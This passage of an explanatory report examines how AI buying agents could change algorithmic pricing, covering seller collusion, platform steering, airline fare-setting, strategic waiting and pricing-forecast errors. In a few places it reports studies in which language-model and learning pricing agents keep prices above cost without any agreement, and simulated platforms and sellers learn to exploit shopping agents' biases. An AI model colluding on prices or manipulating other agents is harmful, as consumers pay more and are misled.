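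With language models, the result depended on how the seller used them. Models that posted one price each round, using the full record of past prices including the rival's, kept prices high. Models that received only a summary of their past results, and every 25 rounds issued a set of probabilities from which the program drew its prices, moved their prices towards cost. In mixed markets, a model posting one price a round set it high, and a rival without access to that price learned to stay just below it. The model then briefly cut its price to win some sales before raising it again. This pattern recurred and could keep both sellers' prices above cost, even though every buyer took the better offer.

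So getting all buyers to compare prices is not enough to break up high prices, and the five-seller market suggests why. If 95% of buyers compare instead of 75%, a seller that cuts its price earns 0.48 instead of 0.40 in the first round, which raises its gain from cutting from 0.30 to 0.38. But each seller then earns only 0.005 a round in the price war, so it loses 0.095 a round instead of 0.075. A war of four rounds still cancels the gain.

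That holds for any share of comparing buyers. With S sellers, a share r of random buyers and a margin of m at the high price, a seller that cuts its price gains m(1 − r)(1 − 1/S) once and loses m(1 − r)/S in each round of the price war that follows. The ratio of the gain to the loss per round is S − 1, which doesn't depend on r. The war therefore has to last one round to cancel the gain if there are two sellers, and nine rounds if there are ten. This assumes that rivals see every cut, respond one round later and can keep the war going, none of which is certain with ten sellers.

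A round in this calculation is the time that rivals take to respond. A seller that cuts its price gains extra sales only until rivals match it, so faster repricing protects high prices. The gain also depends on how quickly buyers notice the cut. If shoppers take a day to notice and rivals match the cut within an hour, it wins almost no customers, and the seller has little reason to make it. Agents that check prices every few minutes would restore the incentive, so they should make the most difference where rivals reprice faster than people notice cuts but more slowly than agents do.

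### Two airlines and agents that hold back

Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Agentic AI*, suggest that agents might do better by not rushing to the cheapest seller. In their thought experiment, which has no model or data behind it, software sets fares for two airlines and each traveller has a buying agent. Both fares are high, and then one airline cuts its fare. If all the agents switch to it at once, the rival's bookings collapse, the rival starts a long fare war, and both programs learn to keep fares high. If the agents move only some of the bookings, the airline that cut gains little and the rival may not punish the cut. Mukherjee and Chang argue that the threat of punishment then weakens and fares drift down.

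Suppose two airlines evenly split the 200 people who fly a route each day. Each passenger costs an airline $200, and nobody will pay more than $300. If both charge $300, each earns $10,000 a day. If one drops to $299 and all the buying agents switch to it, it earns $19,800 that day. But if the rival then retaliates by selling at cost, the first airline earns nothing, so one day of fare war cancels the $9,800 gain.

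If the agents move only a fifth of the rival's passengers, the airline that cut its fare earns $11,880, a gain of $1,880. But the fare war is also milder. When the rival sells at $200, the first airline can go back to $300 and keep 80 of its 100 passengers, because the agents again move only a fifth. The war then costs it $2,000 a day, so one day again cancels the gain.

Holding back therefore helps only if the rival doesn't retaliate. Software that looks only at its own sales might not react to losing 20 passengers, but the programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulations tracked the rival's price, and the German stations appear to do so too. Even if the rival doesn't react, the airline has no reason to go below $299. Agents that hold back are in effect random buyers, so if the two airlines undercut each other step by step, the fare falls only to about $267, where an airline earns as much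 by charging $300 to the 80 passengers who stay with it. When all the agents switch, the same process can take the fare down almost to $200.

An agent booking one seat must either take the cheaper fare or turn it down, and it has little incentive to turn it down. If it refuses a $50 saving, its owner loses the full $50, while any later fall in fares benefits every traveller. A company running agents for a large share of travellers could coordinate these refusals, but it would have to decide which customers pay more.

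Agents could instead wait to buy from either airline until one cuts its fare. Suppose that, besides the 200 daily passengers, 400 people with flexible dates have set price triggers at $280. The first airline to cut its fare to $280 sells 600 tickets, if it has the seats, and earns $48,000 in a day, $38,000 more than usual. A fare war costing it $10,000 a day would take almost four days to cancel that gain. Waiting for a cut is more plausible than declining a bargain, because each agent is doing what its owner wants. But the strategy depends on the airline knowing or finding out about the triggers.

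### Steering buyers to the seller that cuts

A marketplace can reward price cuts by choosing which sellers its customers see. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied two ways of doing this, in theory and with Q-learning sellers. The figures here come from their 2020 draft. Under the simpler rule, a chosen share of buyers sees only the cheapest product and the rest see everything. A buyer who sees only the cheapest product is much like one whose agent always picks the cheapest offer, so the rule is a fair stand-in for testing how many buyers need agents to break up high prices.

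In simulations with two sellers of close substitutes, the pricing algorithms charged 1.74 without steering, compared with a competitive price of 1.10. Steering a small share of buyers raised prices, which began to fall only after about a third of buyers were steered. With all buyers steered, the price was 8% lower than without steering, at about 1.60 for a product that cost 1.00 to supply. Consumer surplus rose by 35%, because even a modest cut matters to buyers paying so much above cost.

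When the products differed more, steering everyone lowered prices by 7% but also reduced consumer surplus by 7%, because the lower price didn't make up for losing the chance to buy a product they liked better. Good buying agents would avoid part of that loss by considering their owners' tastes, but they would then send fewer buyers to the cheapest seller.

Steering worked better when the sellers were less patient, meaning their pricing programs gave less weight to future profit. The programs normally counted the next round's profit at 95% of its value. When they counted it at 85%, steering helped buyers of the differing products whenever it covered at least 73% of those buyers. A program that reprices every minute has almost no reason to discount the next minute's profit, so fast repricing makes steering less effective. With three patient sellers, simple steering almost never helped buyers.

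The more elaborate rule rewards a price cut for longer. The seller that wins the display slot keeps it in the next round unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin (0.30 in most of the simulations). To punish a price cut, rivals therefore have to undercut the new price by more than that margin, and the seller that made the cut keeps its customers in the meantime. In theory, a large enough margin prevents sellers from holding prices high, even if they care about future profits almost as much as present ones.

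In the simulations, prices of the differing products fell by up to 18% under this rule, to about 1.38, which is below the 1.47 that competing sellers would charge without steering. Consumer surplus rose by 25% for these products and by 75% for the close substitutes. With three sellers, buyers gained in 97.8% of the combinations of learning settings. The benefit shrank sharply when the platform steered every buyer. A seller without the slot then sold nothing at almost any price, so its program could not learn that a lower price would help. Even the smallest share of unsteered buyers prevented this.

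This kind of loyalty is useful because it protects the seller that cut its price first from retaliation, whereas loyalty to a seller whatever it charges gives that seller a reason to keep its price high. Buying agents could in principle follow the same rule, but they would pass up offers as much as 0.30 cheaper, and their owners would bear the cost, as with the airline passengers. A marketplace doesn't face this problem, because its customers never see the offers they are missing.

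However, a marketplace needs a reason to adopt steering rules that lower prices. Many platforms take a percentage of sales, and in these simulations the rules reduced revenue per customer. For close substitutes, the platform would break even on the elaborate rule if each 1% rise in consumer surplus brought in about 0.3% more customers. For the differing products, it would need about 2% more, which is a lot to expect. A platform can also use its rankings against buyers. In the simulations in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026), platforms that controlled the rankings and sellers that wrote the product descriptions each learned, without any agreement, to exploit the biases of shopping agents.

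## Can airlines still raise fares towards departure if agents know when to buy?

The sellers in those simulations never ran out of stock, and their products never expired. But an airline has a fixed number of seats on each flight, and an empty seat is worth nothing after take-off. *The Welfare Effects of Dynamic Pricing* (Williams, 2021) tracked more than 12,000 US flights and found that fares typically doubled in the sixty days before departure.

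A buying agent can easily learn that fares rise towards departure, but this mostly leads it to buy early, which is when airlines want leisure travellers to buy anyway. The rise depends on business travellers who find out late that they need to fly, and an agent can't book early for someone who doesn't yet know about the trip. Agents are a bigger threat to the irregular price cuts that airlines make when a flight sells slowly, because waiting for those can save money.

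### Why fares rise

People going on holiday usually book weeks ahead and can choose another date or destination if the fare is too high, while people going to a meeting often book days ahead and have to be there. An airline that raises its fares as departure approaches charges each group closer to the most that group would pay.

Fares also respond to how a flight is selling. If it sells quickly, each remaining seat becomes more valuable, since the airline may later have to turn away someone who would have paid more. If it sells slowly, the airline may cut the fare.

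Williams measured both effects on fifty US routes where only one airline flew nonstop, most of them served by Alaska Airlines. The data are each day's cheapest economy fare and the airlines' online seat maps, where a newly occupied seat indicates a booking. In the model fitted to these data, business and leisure travellers arrive at random, and the mix changes over time. Each day the airline picks the fare that maximises its expected revenue, given the seats and days left.

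Airlines sold 2.7% more seats by changing the fare than by charging one fare throughout. Leisure travellers gained from low early fares, but business travellers lost more, so consumer surplus fell by 6.3%. The airlines' extra revenue exceeded this loss, raising the total benefit to airlines and travellers by 1%. The version published in 2022 also found that leisure travellers who book early gain.

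About two thirds of the extra revenue came from charging more as the mix of travellers changed. The other third came from responding to unexpectedly high or low sales more than 21 days before departure. Agents that wait for price cuts mainly threaten this second part, because waiting only makes tickets more expensive when fares rise with the changing mix of travellers.

Williams's model assumes that nobody waits, so it can't show how fares would change if many people did. It also leaves out competition, although fares followed similar patterns on six routes with two airlines. In *Dynamic Price Competition*, Betancourt, Hortaçsu and colleagues model airlines that compete for the same travellers. They find that a force they call the "Bertrand scarcity trap" can make airlines sell seats too quickly, leaving fewer for late travellers who may need them more.

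### How many seats to hold back

An airline that sells cheap seats early must decide when to stop. Littlewood's rule, from 1972, gives the answer for two fares. The airline should hold back seats until the chance that full-fare demand exceeds the number held equals the discount fare divided by the full fare:

P(D > y) = discount fare / full fare

Here D is the number of people who will want a full-fare ticket, and y is the protection level, the number of seats the airline holds back for them.

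Suppose the fares are $100 and $400, and full-fare demand is normally distributed with a mean of 50 seats and a standard deviation of 15. The airline can sell a seat now for $100 or hold it for a chance to sell it at $400.

| Seats already held back | Chance that full-fare demand exceeds this | Expected revenue from holding one more |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 75% | $299 |
| 50 | 50% | $200 |
| 60 | 25% | $101 |
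| 70 | 9% | $36 |

The airline does best to hold about 60 seats for buyers who will pay $400. On a plane with 150 seats, it therefore sells at most 90 at $100. It protects ten more seats than it expects to need because it loses only $100 if a protected seat flies empty, but $300 if it sells a seat for $100 that someone would have bought for $400. If demand were harder to forecast, with a standard deviation of 30, it would protect about 70.

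Real airlines have more than two fares. IATA, the airlines' trade association, describes a system of centrally filed fares and 26 booking classes that dates from US deregulation in the early 1980s. Airlines open and close these classes as bookings come in, according to the trade publication Business Travel News.

Littlewood's rule assumes that discount customers book first and that full-fare customers don't take the cheap seats. Airlines enforce this partly with advance-purchase deadlines. Williams lists four fares that Alaska filed for one route. The three cheapest, from $174.60 to $217.60, required booking at least 14 days ahead, and the fourth cost $334 with no deadline. If those were the only choices, a traveller who booked 13 days before departure would pay $334 even if the plane was half empty.

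An agent could get around the deadline by booking before its owner is sure of travelling. If the early ticket costs $100, the late one costs $400 and neither is refundable, buying early is cheaper on average whenever the chance of needing the trip exceeds 25%. That threshold is the ratio of the early fare to the late fare, which also sets the airline's protection level.

Suppose an airline has 20 customers who each have a 50% chance of needing to fly. If they wait until they know, about ten of them pay $400, and the airline earns $4,000. If their agents all buy early at $100, it earns $2,000. About ten of those seats will go unused, though the airline can resell some by overbooking. Few people would bother to book this way themselves, but software with access to a work calendar could do it routinely. This is only a hypothetical calculation so far, and an employer might not want to pay for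 flights that nobody takes.

### When it pays to wait

A strategic buyer is one who times purchases in expectation of future prices. Suppose a traveller values a seat at $300 and sees a fare of $200 today. With probability 0.6 the fare will fall to $150, and otherwise it will rise to $260. Buying now gives the traveller a consumer surplus of $100. Waiting gives

0.6 × (300 − 150) + 0.4 × (300 − 260) = 106

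so an agent that maximises expected surplus waits. The advantage is only $6, and it disappears if the chance of a fall is below about 55%.

A 6% chance that the flight sells out is also enough to make buying now the better choice. A traveller who values the trip at $500 gains the same $6 from waiting but loses more if the flight sells out, so a 2% chance is enough. The travellers whom airlines most want to charge high fares therefore have the least reason to wait, however good their software is.

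A better forecast makes waiting more valuable. Suppose the agent uses a tool that predicts whether the fare will rise or fall, and the tool is right with probability a in either case. The traveller then pays 224 − 54a dollars on average.

| What the traveller does | Average fare paid |
|---|---|
| Buys now | $200 |
| Always waits | $194 |
| Follows a tool that is right 80% of the time | $181 |
| Follows a tool that is always right | $170 |

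At 55% accuracy, the tool is no better than always waiting. Accuracy also varies with the market. Hopper, Kayak, Google Flights and AirHint base their predictions largely on past fares. Hospitality Today's *Airfare algorithms face new limits* (2026) reports that these predictions became less reliable as fuel costs, political instability and capacity cuts disrupted the usual patterns. If many agents rely on the same past fares, they will make the same mistakes at the same time.

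Free cancellation can replace a good forecast. The agent books at $200, keeps looking, and rebooks if the fare falls to $150. The average price is then $170, the same as if the agent had known future fares, and the traveller can't be left without a seat. *Situation Room Provocation*, from the newsletter Trusted Agents, says hotel guests already do this and argues that agents can manage more overlapping bookings than a person could keep track of. Booking and cancelling this way also makes the seller's forecasts less accurate.

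### Selling to buyers who expect a discount

Ronald Coase pointed out in 1972 that a monopolist can lose its power over prices because buyers expect it to cut them. Suppose an airline has plenty of seats, and 40 travellers would pay $300 and 60 would pay $100. Charging $300 throughout earns $12,000. Charging $300 first and $100 later earns $18,000 if the first 40 don't expect the cut. If they do, they wait, everyone pays $100, and the airline earns $10,000.

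The airline would rather promise to keep the fare at $300. But once the 40 have bought, cutting the fare brings in another $6,000, so buyers have no reason to believe the promise. Agents that recognise past discounts would make this problem worse, because a seller could no longer count on customers not noticing the discounts.

If travellers arrive in the reverse order, the 60 leisure travellers book first at $100 and the 40 business travellers book later at $300. The airline earns $18,000 without promising anything, and nobody gains by waiting. This is why airlines can raise fares towards departure even when everyone knows they will.

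Shops can't count on the customers who will pay the most to arrive last. *Intertemporal Price Discrimination with Time-Varying Valuations* (Araman and Fayad, 2020) reviews models of sellers with a constant flow of new customers, and in several of them the most profitable policy is a repeating cycle of prices. Besbes and Lobel (2015) proved this for strategic buyers who differ in how much they will pay and how long they will wait.

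For example, suppose three new customers who would pay $300 and six who would pay $100 arrive at a shop each week, and making the product costs nothing. A constant price of either $300 or $100 earns $900 a week. If the shop charges $300 for three weeks and $100 in the fourth, and the poorer customers wait for the sale while the richer ones buy immediately, it earns an average of $1,350 a week. If the richer customers have agents that also wait for the sale, everyone pays $100 and the shop earns $900 a week again.

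The cycle works because the customers who pay more are also less patient. Agents make waiting easier for everybody, so customers differ less in patience and sales become less profitable. But agents can't make waiting possible for someone who needs the product today, as most late-booking business travellers do.

Resold event tickets expire as airline seats do, but a reseller often has only one. *Dynamic Pricing of an Expiring Item under Strategic Buyers with Stochastic Arrival* (Choi, Kwon and Min, 2025) models a seller who publishes a schedule of falling or constant prices in advance. Buyers arrive at random, see the whole schedule, and choose when to buy. The only drawback to waiting is the risk that someone else takes the ticket, so their position is close to that of a person with an agent. The seller wants to sell early as well as at a high price.

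The best price schedule for the seller depends on how much buyers compete with each other. With few buyers, a constant price is best. Suppose buyers' valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $100, and the price is due to fall from $80 to $40. A buyer who expects no rivals waits for $40, so the seller gets $40 from the 60% of buyers who value the ticket at $40 or more, or $24 per buyer on average. A constant price of $50 gives buyers no reason to wait and earns $25 per buyer.

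With many buyers, waiting risks losing the ticket, so people buy almost as soon as the price falls to what the ticket is worth to them. The seller's best strategy is then to cut the price each day by the amount they would give up to sell a day sooner. If that amount is $2, the price starts at $100 and falls by $2 a day, and the exact number of buyers doesn't matter as long as there are many. A seller who doesn't mind when the ticket sells does better by keeping the price high until just before the ticket expires and then dropping it sharply. By then many buyers have gathered, and the sharp drop works much like an auction.

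Agents therefore don't necessarily gain by being patient. An agent waiting for a seat is in a strong position if nobody else wants it, but a hundred agents waiting for the last few seats have to compete with each other. The airline's case also differs from Choi and colleagues' model, in which prices never rise because late buyers value the ticket no more than early ones do.

### How many travellers already wait

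People were timing their flight purchases long before AI agents could do it for them. Li, Granados and Netessine (2013), in *Are Consumers Strategic?*, estimated how many people did this. They combined airlines' posted fares with booking records to see whether demand on a given day depended on later fares as well as the current one. If bookings just before a fare cut are lower than the current fare would suggest, some people probably waited for the cut.

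The estimated share of strategic travellers depends on what they are assumed to foresee, so the researchers tried different assumptions, including that these travellers know future fares exactly. The published version of *Are Consumers Strategic?* puts the share at 5.2% on the route at the lower quartile and 19.2% on the route at the upper quartile. The share was higher for shorter trips with better alternatives to flying. An earlier dissertation, Li's *Empirical Studies Of Revenue Management Practices* (2012), estimates a range of 4.9% to 44.9% and finds that taking these travellers into account would raise revenue by 3–5% on certain routes.

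Li and colleagues found that most strategic travellers appeared either at the start of the booking period or close to departure, and that their presence doesn't necessarily reduce an airline's revenue. The airline still gains revenue when a customer waits and then buys a seat that would otherwise have flown empty.

These estimates are more than a decade old and describe people who had to decide for themselves when to look again. Agents could raise the share a great deal, but nobody has measured by how much. They could also change the airlines' booking data. In Williams's sample, flights sold less than one seat a day on average, and fares often stayed flat or fell when nobody booked. On such a flight, a few agents waiting for a lower fare could cause the fare to drop.

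### What airlines' newer software changes

Conventional revenue management systems choose among a limited number of filed fares, but IATA reports that airlines are moving to much finer price points. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Airline Revenue Management* (2026), Fiig, chief scientist at the airline software supplier Amadeus, asks whether AI will replace the older systems or improve them. One approach in the article keeps the older system and adds a learned correction to its price. If the system recommends $200 and the model has learned that travellers on this kind of trip, given what competitors charge, will accept slightly more, the airline might charge $212. The AI can also try different prices where there is too little past data to learn from.

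In July 2025, Delta's president, Glen Hauenstein, told investors that the airline was using AI to price around 3% of its domestic flights, according to Skift's *Aviation’s New Third Rail* (2025). The startup Fetcherr supplied the AI. Critics seized on a Fetcherr white paper that described an "exploitation phase", according to Hospitality Today's *AI pricing in airlines sparks backlash over ‘exploitation phase’ fares* (2025). In machine learning, exploitation ordinarily means using the best option found so far, after trying different ones, so the phrase is less sinister than it sounds, though the purpose is still to raise the airline's revenue. Delta and Fetcherr deny using personal data to set individual prices, but Hospitality Today reports that earlier statements and marketing suggested a longer-term aim of tailoring fares to each traveller.

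Airlines' AI pricing software could reduce the benefit of waiting to buy, even if every traveller sees the same fare. PYMNTS's *Airlines’ AI-Powered Pricing Could Mean Fewer Cheap Fares* summarises a Bloomberg report that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic are using AI to react faster and close the gaps that let people find cheaper flights. Bryan Terry, an analyst at Alton Aviation Consultancy, expects fares to rise and fall more often, and travellers on quieter flights could benefit.

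Frequent fare changes include more cuts, which give a buying agent more chances to buy cheaply. But a fare that moves in small steps for many reasons is harder to predict than one that moves between a few filed levels. There is little public evidence so far on how the software has affected fares. Neither Hauenstein's 3% nor the marketing material shows whether travellers on those flights paid more.

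### What airlines can do in reply

An airline can remove the reason to wait by promising not to cut its fares. Whether this pays depends on how many travellers would otherwise wait. Suppose 120 people look at the $200 fare from the earlier example, each valuing the seat at $300. Those who buy immediately pay $200, and those who wait pay $194 on average, so the promise earns the airline $6 for each person who would have waited. But the airline can no longer cut the fare to fill spare seats when the flight sells slowly. If there was a 0.6 probability that a cut to $150 would have attracted four extra passengers, the promise costs the airline $360 on average. It therefore pays only if more than 60 of the 120 people would have waited.

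If 5.2% to 19.2% of travellers wait for lower fares, the range Li and colleagues estimated, the airline gains between about $37 and $138 by promising not to cut fares. The promise would cost it $360, so it should keep cutting them. The promise pays only once more than half of the 120 travellers have agents that wait. The spread of agents could therefore end the discounts they look for, and the people who lose out would include those who can only afford to fly at $150.

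If a cut would attract only one extra passenger, as it might on a business route, promising never to lower fares costs the airline $90 and becomes profitable once 15 of the 120 travellers wait. This fits Li and colleagues' simulations, based on their estimates, in which the promise was more likely to help airlines on business routes and could reduce revenue on leisure routes. Airlines also tended to benefit more on routes with higher average fares and shorter distances.

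A promise works only if buyers believe it. An agent can check an airline's past fares and ignore a promise that the airline has broken before, so keeping promises becomes more valuable when buyers use agents. Advance-purchase deadlines already work like a commitment in the other direction, because the airline announces the day the cheap fares will end.

An airline can also sell a price freeze, which lets the traveller pay a fee now for the right to buy later at today's fare. In the example, someone with a freeze pays $150 if the fare falls and $200 if it rises, or $170 on average. Waiting without a freeze costs $194 on average, so an agent with an accurate forecast will pay at most $24 for one. At that price, the airline receives $194 on average, the same as if the agent had just waited. It makes extra money only from travellers who would otherwise have booked elsewhere, or who will pay more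 for certainty than the odds justify. For example, someone who dreads paying $260 might pay $35 for the freeze.

Free cancellation lets an agent rebook at no charge when the price falls. Airlines and hotels could respond to constant rebooking by charging more for refundable bookings or by offering fewer of them. Travellers who cancel only because their plans change would then face higher prices or have fewer refundable bookings to choose from.

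Fare searches cost airlines money. Skift's *The High Cost of Infinite Search* describes a traveller, Kiruba Shankar, who used an AI coding agent to find one ticket on the Etihad Airways website. The agent collected 881,076 fare options by checking every date in a month-long range and every stopover on four routes. For people with flexible plans, looking for a cheaper flight, as this agent did, may be a more effective way to avoid a rising fare than looking for a better time to buy. Searching on this scale resembles the arms race in automated price checks that Greenwald and Kephart predicted.

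Airlines' most direct response is to block agents. *United Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights For Customers* (Vasile, 2026) reports that on 11 November 2026 United became the first US airline to announce that it would block third-party AI agents from booking for travellers. The ban also covers bookings through travel agencies and price aggregators. United cites security, because agents may expose passengers' account details or make unintended purchases, and regulation, because passengers must confirm in person that their bags contain no banned items. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026) gives the same reasons, and neither article mentions fares.

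The ban makes price triggers much harder to use on United, because software can no longer complete the purchase the moment a fare drops. It does less to stop travellers from timing their purchases. They can still get an alert from a fare-tracking service and book the ticket themselves, and on a flight that sells less than one seat a day, a delay of a few minutes will rarely matter.

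## Can agents mislead a seller's pricing algorithm, by accident or on purpose?

In the mug shop, agents that waited for a lower price accidentally misled the pricing program. Airlines ran into a similar error years before buying agents existed.

### How an airline can talk itself into selling cheap seats

Littlewood's rule needs a forecast of full-fare demand, which an airline would naturally base on past full-fare sales. The rule assumes that full-fare travellers don't buy cheap seats. If some do, an airline that releases more cheap seats sells fewer full-fare ones, mistakes the drop for weak demand, and releases still more cheap seats on the next flight. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses this loop, known as the spiral-down effect, which some practitioners already knew about.

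Suppose a plane has 100 seats, and the fares are $100 and $400. Thirty leisure travellers book first and will pay only $100. Fifty others would pay $400 but take a $100 seat if one is left. The airline expects to sell 50 full-fare seats and holds back 60, the same ten-seat margin as in the earlier example of Littlewood's rule. On each later flight, it holds back ten more seats than it sold at full fare on the previous one.

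| Flight | Seats held back | Cheap seats on sale | Full-fare sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 40 | $20,000 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 30 | $17,000 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 20 | $14,000 |
| 4 | 30 | 70 | 10 | $11,000 |
| 5 | 20 | 80 | 0 | $8,000 |

The same 80 people fly every time, so a manager who watches only how full the planes are sees nothing wrong. If the airline had held back 70 seats, it would have earned $23,000 on every flight.

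The loop runs because the plane has 20 spare seats and the airline's margin covers only ten of them, so full-fare sales fall by ten with each flight. With ten more leisure travellers, the margin would cover all the spare seats and the loop would never start. The danger is therefore greatest on flights that sell poorly.

An earlier conference paper of the same name, by Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), covers a harder case. The plane again has 100 seats, but the discount fare is 70% of the full fare and about 150 people want to fly. The first 50 buy only discount tickets, the next 50 buy either but prefer discount tickets, and the last 50 buy only full-fare tickets. The airline believes there are just two groups of about 75 people each, one that buys only discount tickets and one that buys only full-fare tickets.

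The airline does best to hold back 95 seats for full-fare customers. Its mistaken model recommends 70, a moderate error. But when the airline keeps updating the model with its own full-fare sales, the number of seats held back falls to the worst possible value, even if it starts at 100. On a plane that always fills, the airline can't sell more full-fare seats than it holds back, so it mistakes that limit for demand. Because the gap between the fares is so small, Littlewood's rule then sets the limit slightly below recent sales, and the number drops a little with each flight.

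Collecting more data therefore makes this airline worse off. Kleywegt and colleagues assume that its forecasting method is good and that only its beliefs about customers are wrong. They also show that the loop can occur even if the airline sees every customer who wanted a full-fare ticket after the cheap ones sold out, including those it turned away.

### What kept the loop in check

Now suppose only ten of the 50 full-fare travellers look for cheap seats and the other 40 pay $400. On the first flight, those ten take the ten spare cheap seats, and full-fare sales are 40. On the second, the airline releases ten more cheap seats, but no one else is looking for them. Full-fare sales stay at 40 and revenue at $20,000 a flight. The airline loses $3,000 a flight, compared with $15,000 when everyone looks.

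In this example, what protects the airline is that most people don't look. Agents remove that protection, because looking costs them almost nothing.

Most travellers don't search for long. Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues (2021), in *Organizational Structure and Pricing*, studied two years of bookings, clicks and internal forecasts from a large US airline. They found that 91% of buyers took the lowest fare available, but 90% of shoppers finished searching within a day. Only a fifth of the rest, about 2% of all shoppers, ever saw a lower fare on a later search.

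Trading down is therefore limited mostly by timing, along with deadlines that take the cheapest fares off sale before many business travellers start looking. An agent can watch for a cheap fare that reopens after a cancellation, or notice that a flight two hours later still has cheap seats. OAG, a flight-data company, argues in *Airline AI’s Real Battle Moves Below the Interface* (2026) that people get tired or bored of searching, or settle for something good enough, and agents don't.

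Airlines also have people who correct the forecasts. At the airline that Hortaçsu and colleagues studied, the analysts all raised their demand forecasts above what their own models implied because they thought the pricing software set fares too low. On average, their forecasts were 15% higher than actual bookings. By the airline's own estimates, 98% of flights would have earned more at a higher fare if the software had always offered the lowest fare on its menu. Even after the analysts' corrections, 38% of flights would have earned more at a higher fare.

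In the example above, if the airline forecast 15% more full-fare sales than on the last flight, full-fare sales would still reach zero, but on the tenth flight instead of the fifth. Forecasting 20% more would stop the loop, because the airline would then hold back 70 seats from the start.

Shops face a similar problem. If a shop sells out of an item and forecasts next week's demand from this week's sales, it orders too little and sells out again. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) shows stock levels deteriorating this way in a simulation, but notes that any real stock manager would step in and correct the forecast. The paper proposes a forecasting method that accounts for the sales lost while the shelf was empty. A seller that leaves pricing entirely to software loses the manager's corrections, perhaps just as its customers' agents stop overlooking bargains.

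### Forecasts that allow for trading down

The more thorough fix is to stop treating "full-fare demand" as a fixed number and use a choice model, which estimates how likely a customer is to pick each ticket from the ones on sale at the time. *Demand Estimation from Sales Transaction Data* (2020) describes such a model and the problems that arose in applying it to airline data. The model needs past sales, a record of which fares were open, and the airline's market share, which helps to account for customers who bought elsewhere.

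If the airline in the example recorded which fares were open, it could compare its first two flights. It sold ten more cheap seats and ten fewer full-fare seats on the second flight, so each extra cheap seat brought in $100 but lost a $400 sale. The airline would then hold back more seats for full-fare passengers rather than fewer.

The comparison works only if the number of travellers who look for cheap seats stays the same. Suppose ten of the 50 used to look, and the airline's estimate of trading down accounts for those ten. If agents raise the number to 30 within a few months, that estimate will be too low, and the airline will keep releasing too many cheap seats until it has enough new data to correct it.

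Some rules avoid the problem by relying less on data. *On Policies for Single-leg Revenue Management with Limited Demand Information* (2018) discusses one that starts with every fare on sale and closes the lowest once a set share of the seats has sold. Older versions of this rule assumed that customers never trade down, and the paper derives versions that drop the assumption. If a rule doesn't re-estimate demand after each flight, agents' behavior on one flight can't mislead it on the next, but it also misses real changes in demand.

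It's unclear how widely airlines use any of this. The airline that Hortaçsu and colleagues studied still forecast demand for each flight as if customers had no other option, and its pricing code had hardly changed in 25 years. They found job advertisements showing that all major US airlines divide up pricing work in the same way, but the airlines may not all use the same forecasts.

### Do agents' searches push fares up?

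A buying agent might mislead a seller's pricing algorithm just by searching. *Agentic AI Won't Beat Aviation Yield Management*, a newsletter post, claims that an agent makes 8 to 15 searches for each trip its owner intends to book, while a person makes two or three. According to the post, pricing systems mistake the extra searches for demand and raise fares on the routes where the most people use agents. The post gives no data to support this.

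Searches have multiplied. Airlines track the number per ticket sold, which they call the look-to-book ratio. According to Sabre, whose system connects travel agencies with airlines, the ratio was about 10 in the 1990s and 1,000 or more by the end of 2025 (*From Content Complexity to Connected Retailing*, 2025). IATA (2025) puts it at tens of thousands.

Sebastien Gibergues, a former search executive at Amadeus, explains in PhocusWire's *You thought 20,000 search transactions for one ticket sold was bad* how searches might reach 20,000 per ticket. A traveller makes about 20 searches before buying. A comparison site turns each one into about 100 requests to airlines and travel agencies, and online agencies' features, such as fare calendars, multiply these by at least ten. Gibergues expected agents to multiply the total by another ten, as early as 2025.

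These estimates are rough. Burke, in *Look-to-book and the end of the old travel tech architecture*, puts the current ratio at 10,000 to 20,000, warns readers not to take it literally, and treats the agreement between Gibergues and Sabre as a sign that the trend is real. But Sabre's sources include a later PhocusWire article that quotes Gibergues's figures, so their two projections of 200,000 are probably not independent. Sabre's estimate of the current ratio could be a twentieth of Gibergues's.

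Even the lowest of these estimates is hard to reconcile with the newsletter's claim. If pricing systems treated every search as a potential customer, a hundredfold rise in searches per ticket would already have raised fares enormously or forced airlines to stop counting searches. Another three- to sevenfold rise from agents would be small by comparison.

Whether agents can mislead a pricing algorithm depends on its inputs. At the airline that Hortaçsu and colleagues studied, the pricing software combined demand forecasts, the menu of fares and the number of seats. The airline recorded every click on its website, but neither searches nor competitors' prices were a separate input. The academic model in *Optimizing Revenue Maximization and Demand Learning in Airline Revenue Management* (2022) learns only from bookings, which it adds to its records each night.

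Companies that sell to airlines describe searches mainly as a cost or a missed opportunity. PROS, which makes pricing software, calls the look-to-book ratio a useful indicator of "traffic pressure" in *Rethinking the Look-to-Book Ratio*. OAG, which sells search data, calls such data "the missing input" in *Direct Shopping Data built with airlines, governed by airlines* and says most airlines still use older tools that were not built to handle it. OAG has a commercial interest in saying this, but it probably wouldn't say so if most airlines already priced from searches.

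Many searches never reach the airline's pricing system. Comparison sites and booking systems answer a lot of them from stored results, and Sabre says that airlines slow down or block agencies that search too much. Travel Weekly's *NDC platform is working to optimize airfare searches* reports that Accelya, which runs a sales platform for airlines, says its software can recognise "garbage requests" and leave them unanswered. Its example is a bot asking for fares between two cities on a long series of dates. A buying agent would make the same requests for someone with flexible plans, so agents that search too widely may get no answer.

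A related belief is that repeatedly searching for a flight raises the fare you are shown. In 2016, Consumer Reports had testers look up the same flights in a browser with a history of earlier searches and in one with that history cleared. Of 372 searches, 330 gave the same price in both, according to SlashGear's *Can You Really Save Money By Booking Flights In Incognito Mode?*. The search site Kayak attributed the other 42 to fares that changed in the seconds between the two searches. William McGee, who led the test, told Time that the idea might not be entirely a myth. Olivia Natan, one of Hortaçsu's co-authors, says in Walsh (2023), *Researchers peer into the black box of airline pricing*, that the airline's data contradict many such beliefs. Neither study tests what happens when everyone's searches increase together.

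This could change as airlines buy new software. OAG now offers airlines search data from across the industry for dynamic pricing, according to *Airline pricing in 2025*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports that Fetcherr, which supplies Delta's AI pricing, has said it trains its system on "all the data we can get our hands on". It isn't publicly known whether that data includes searches.

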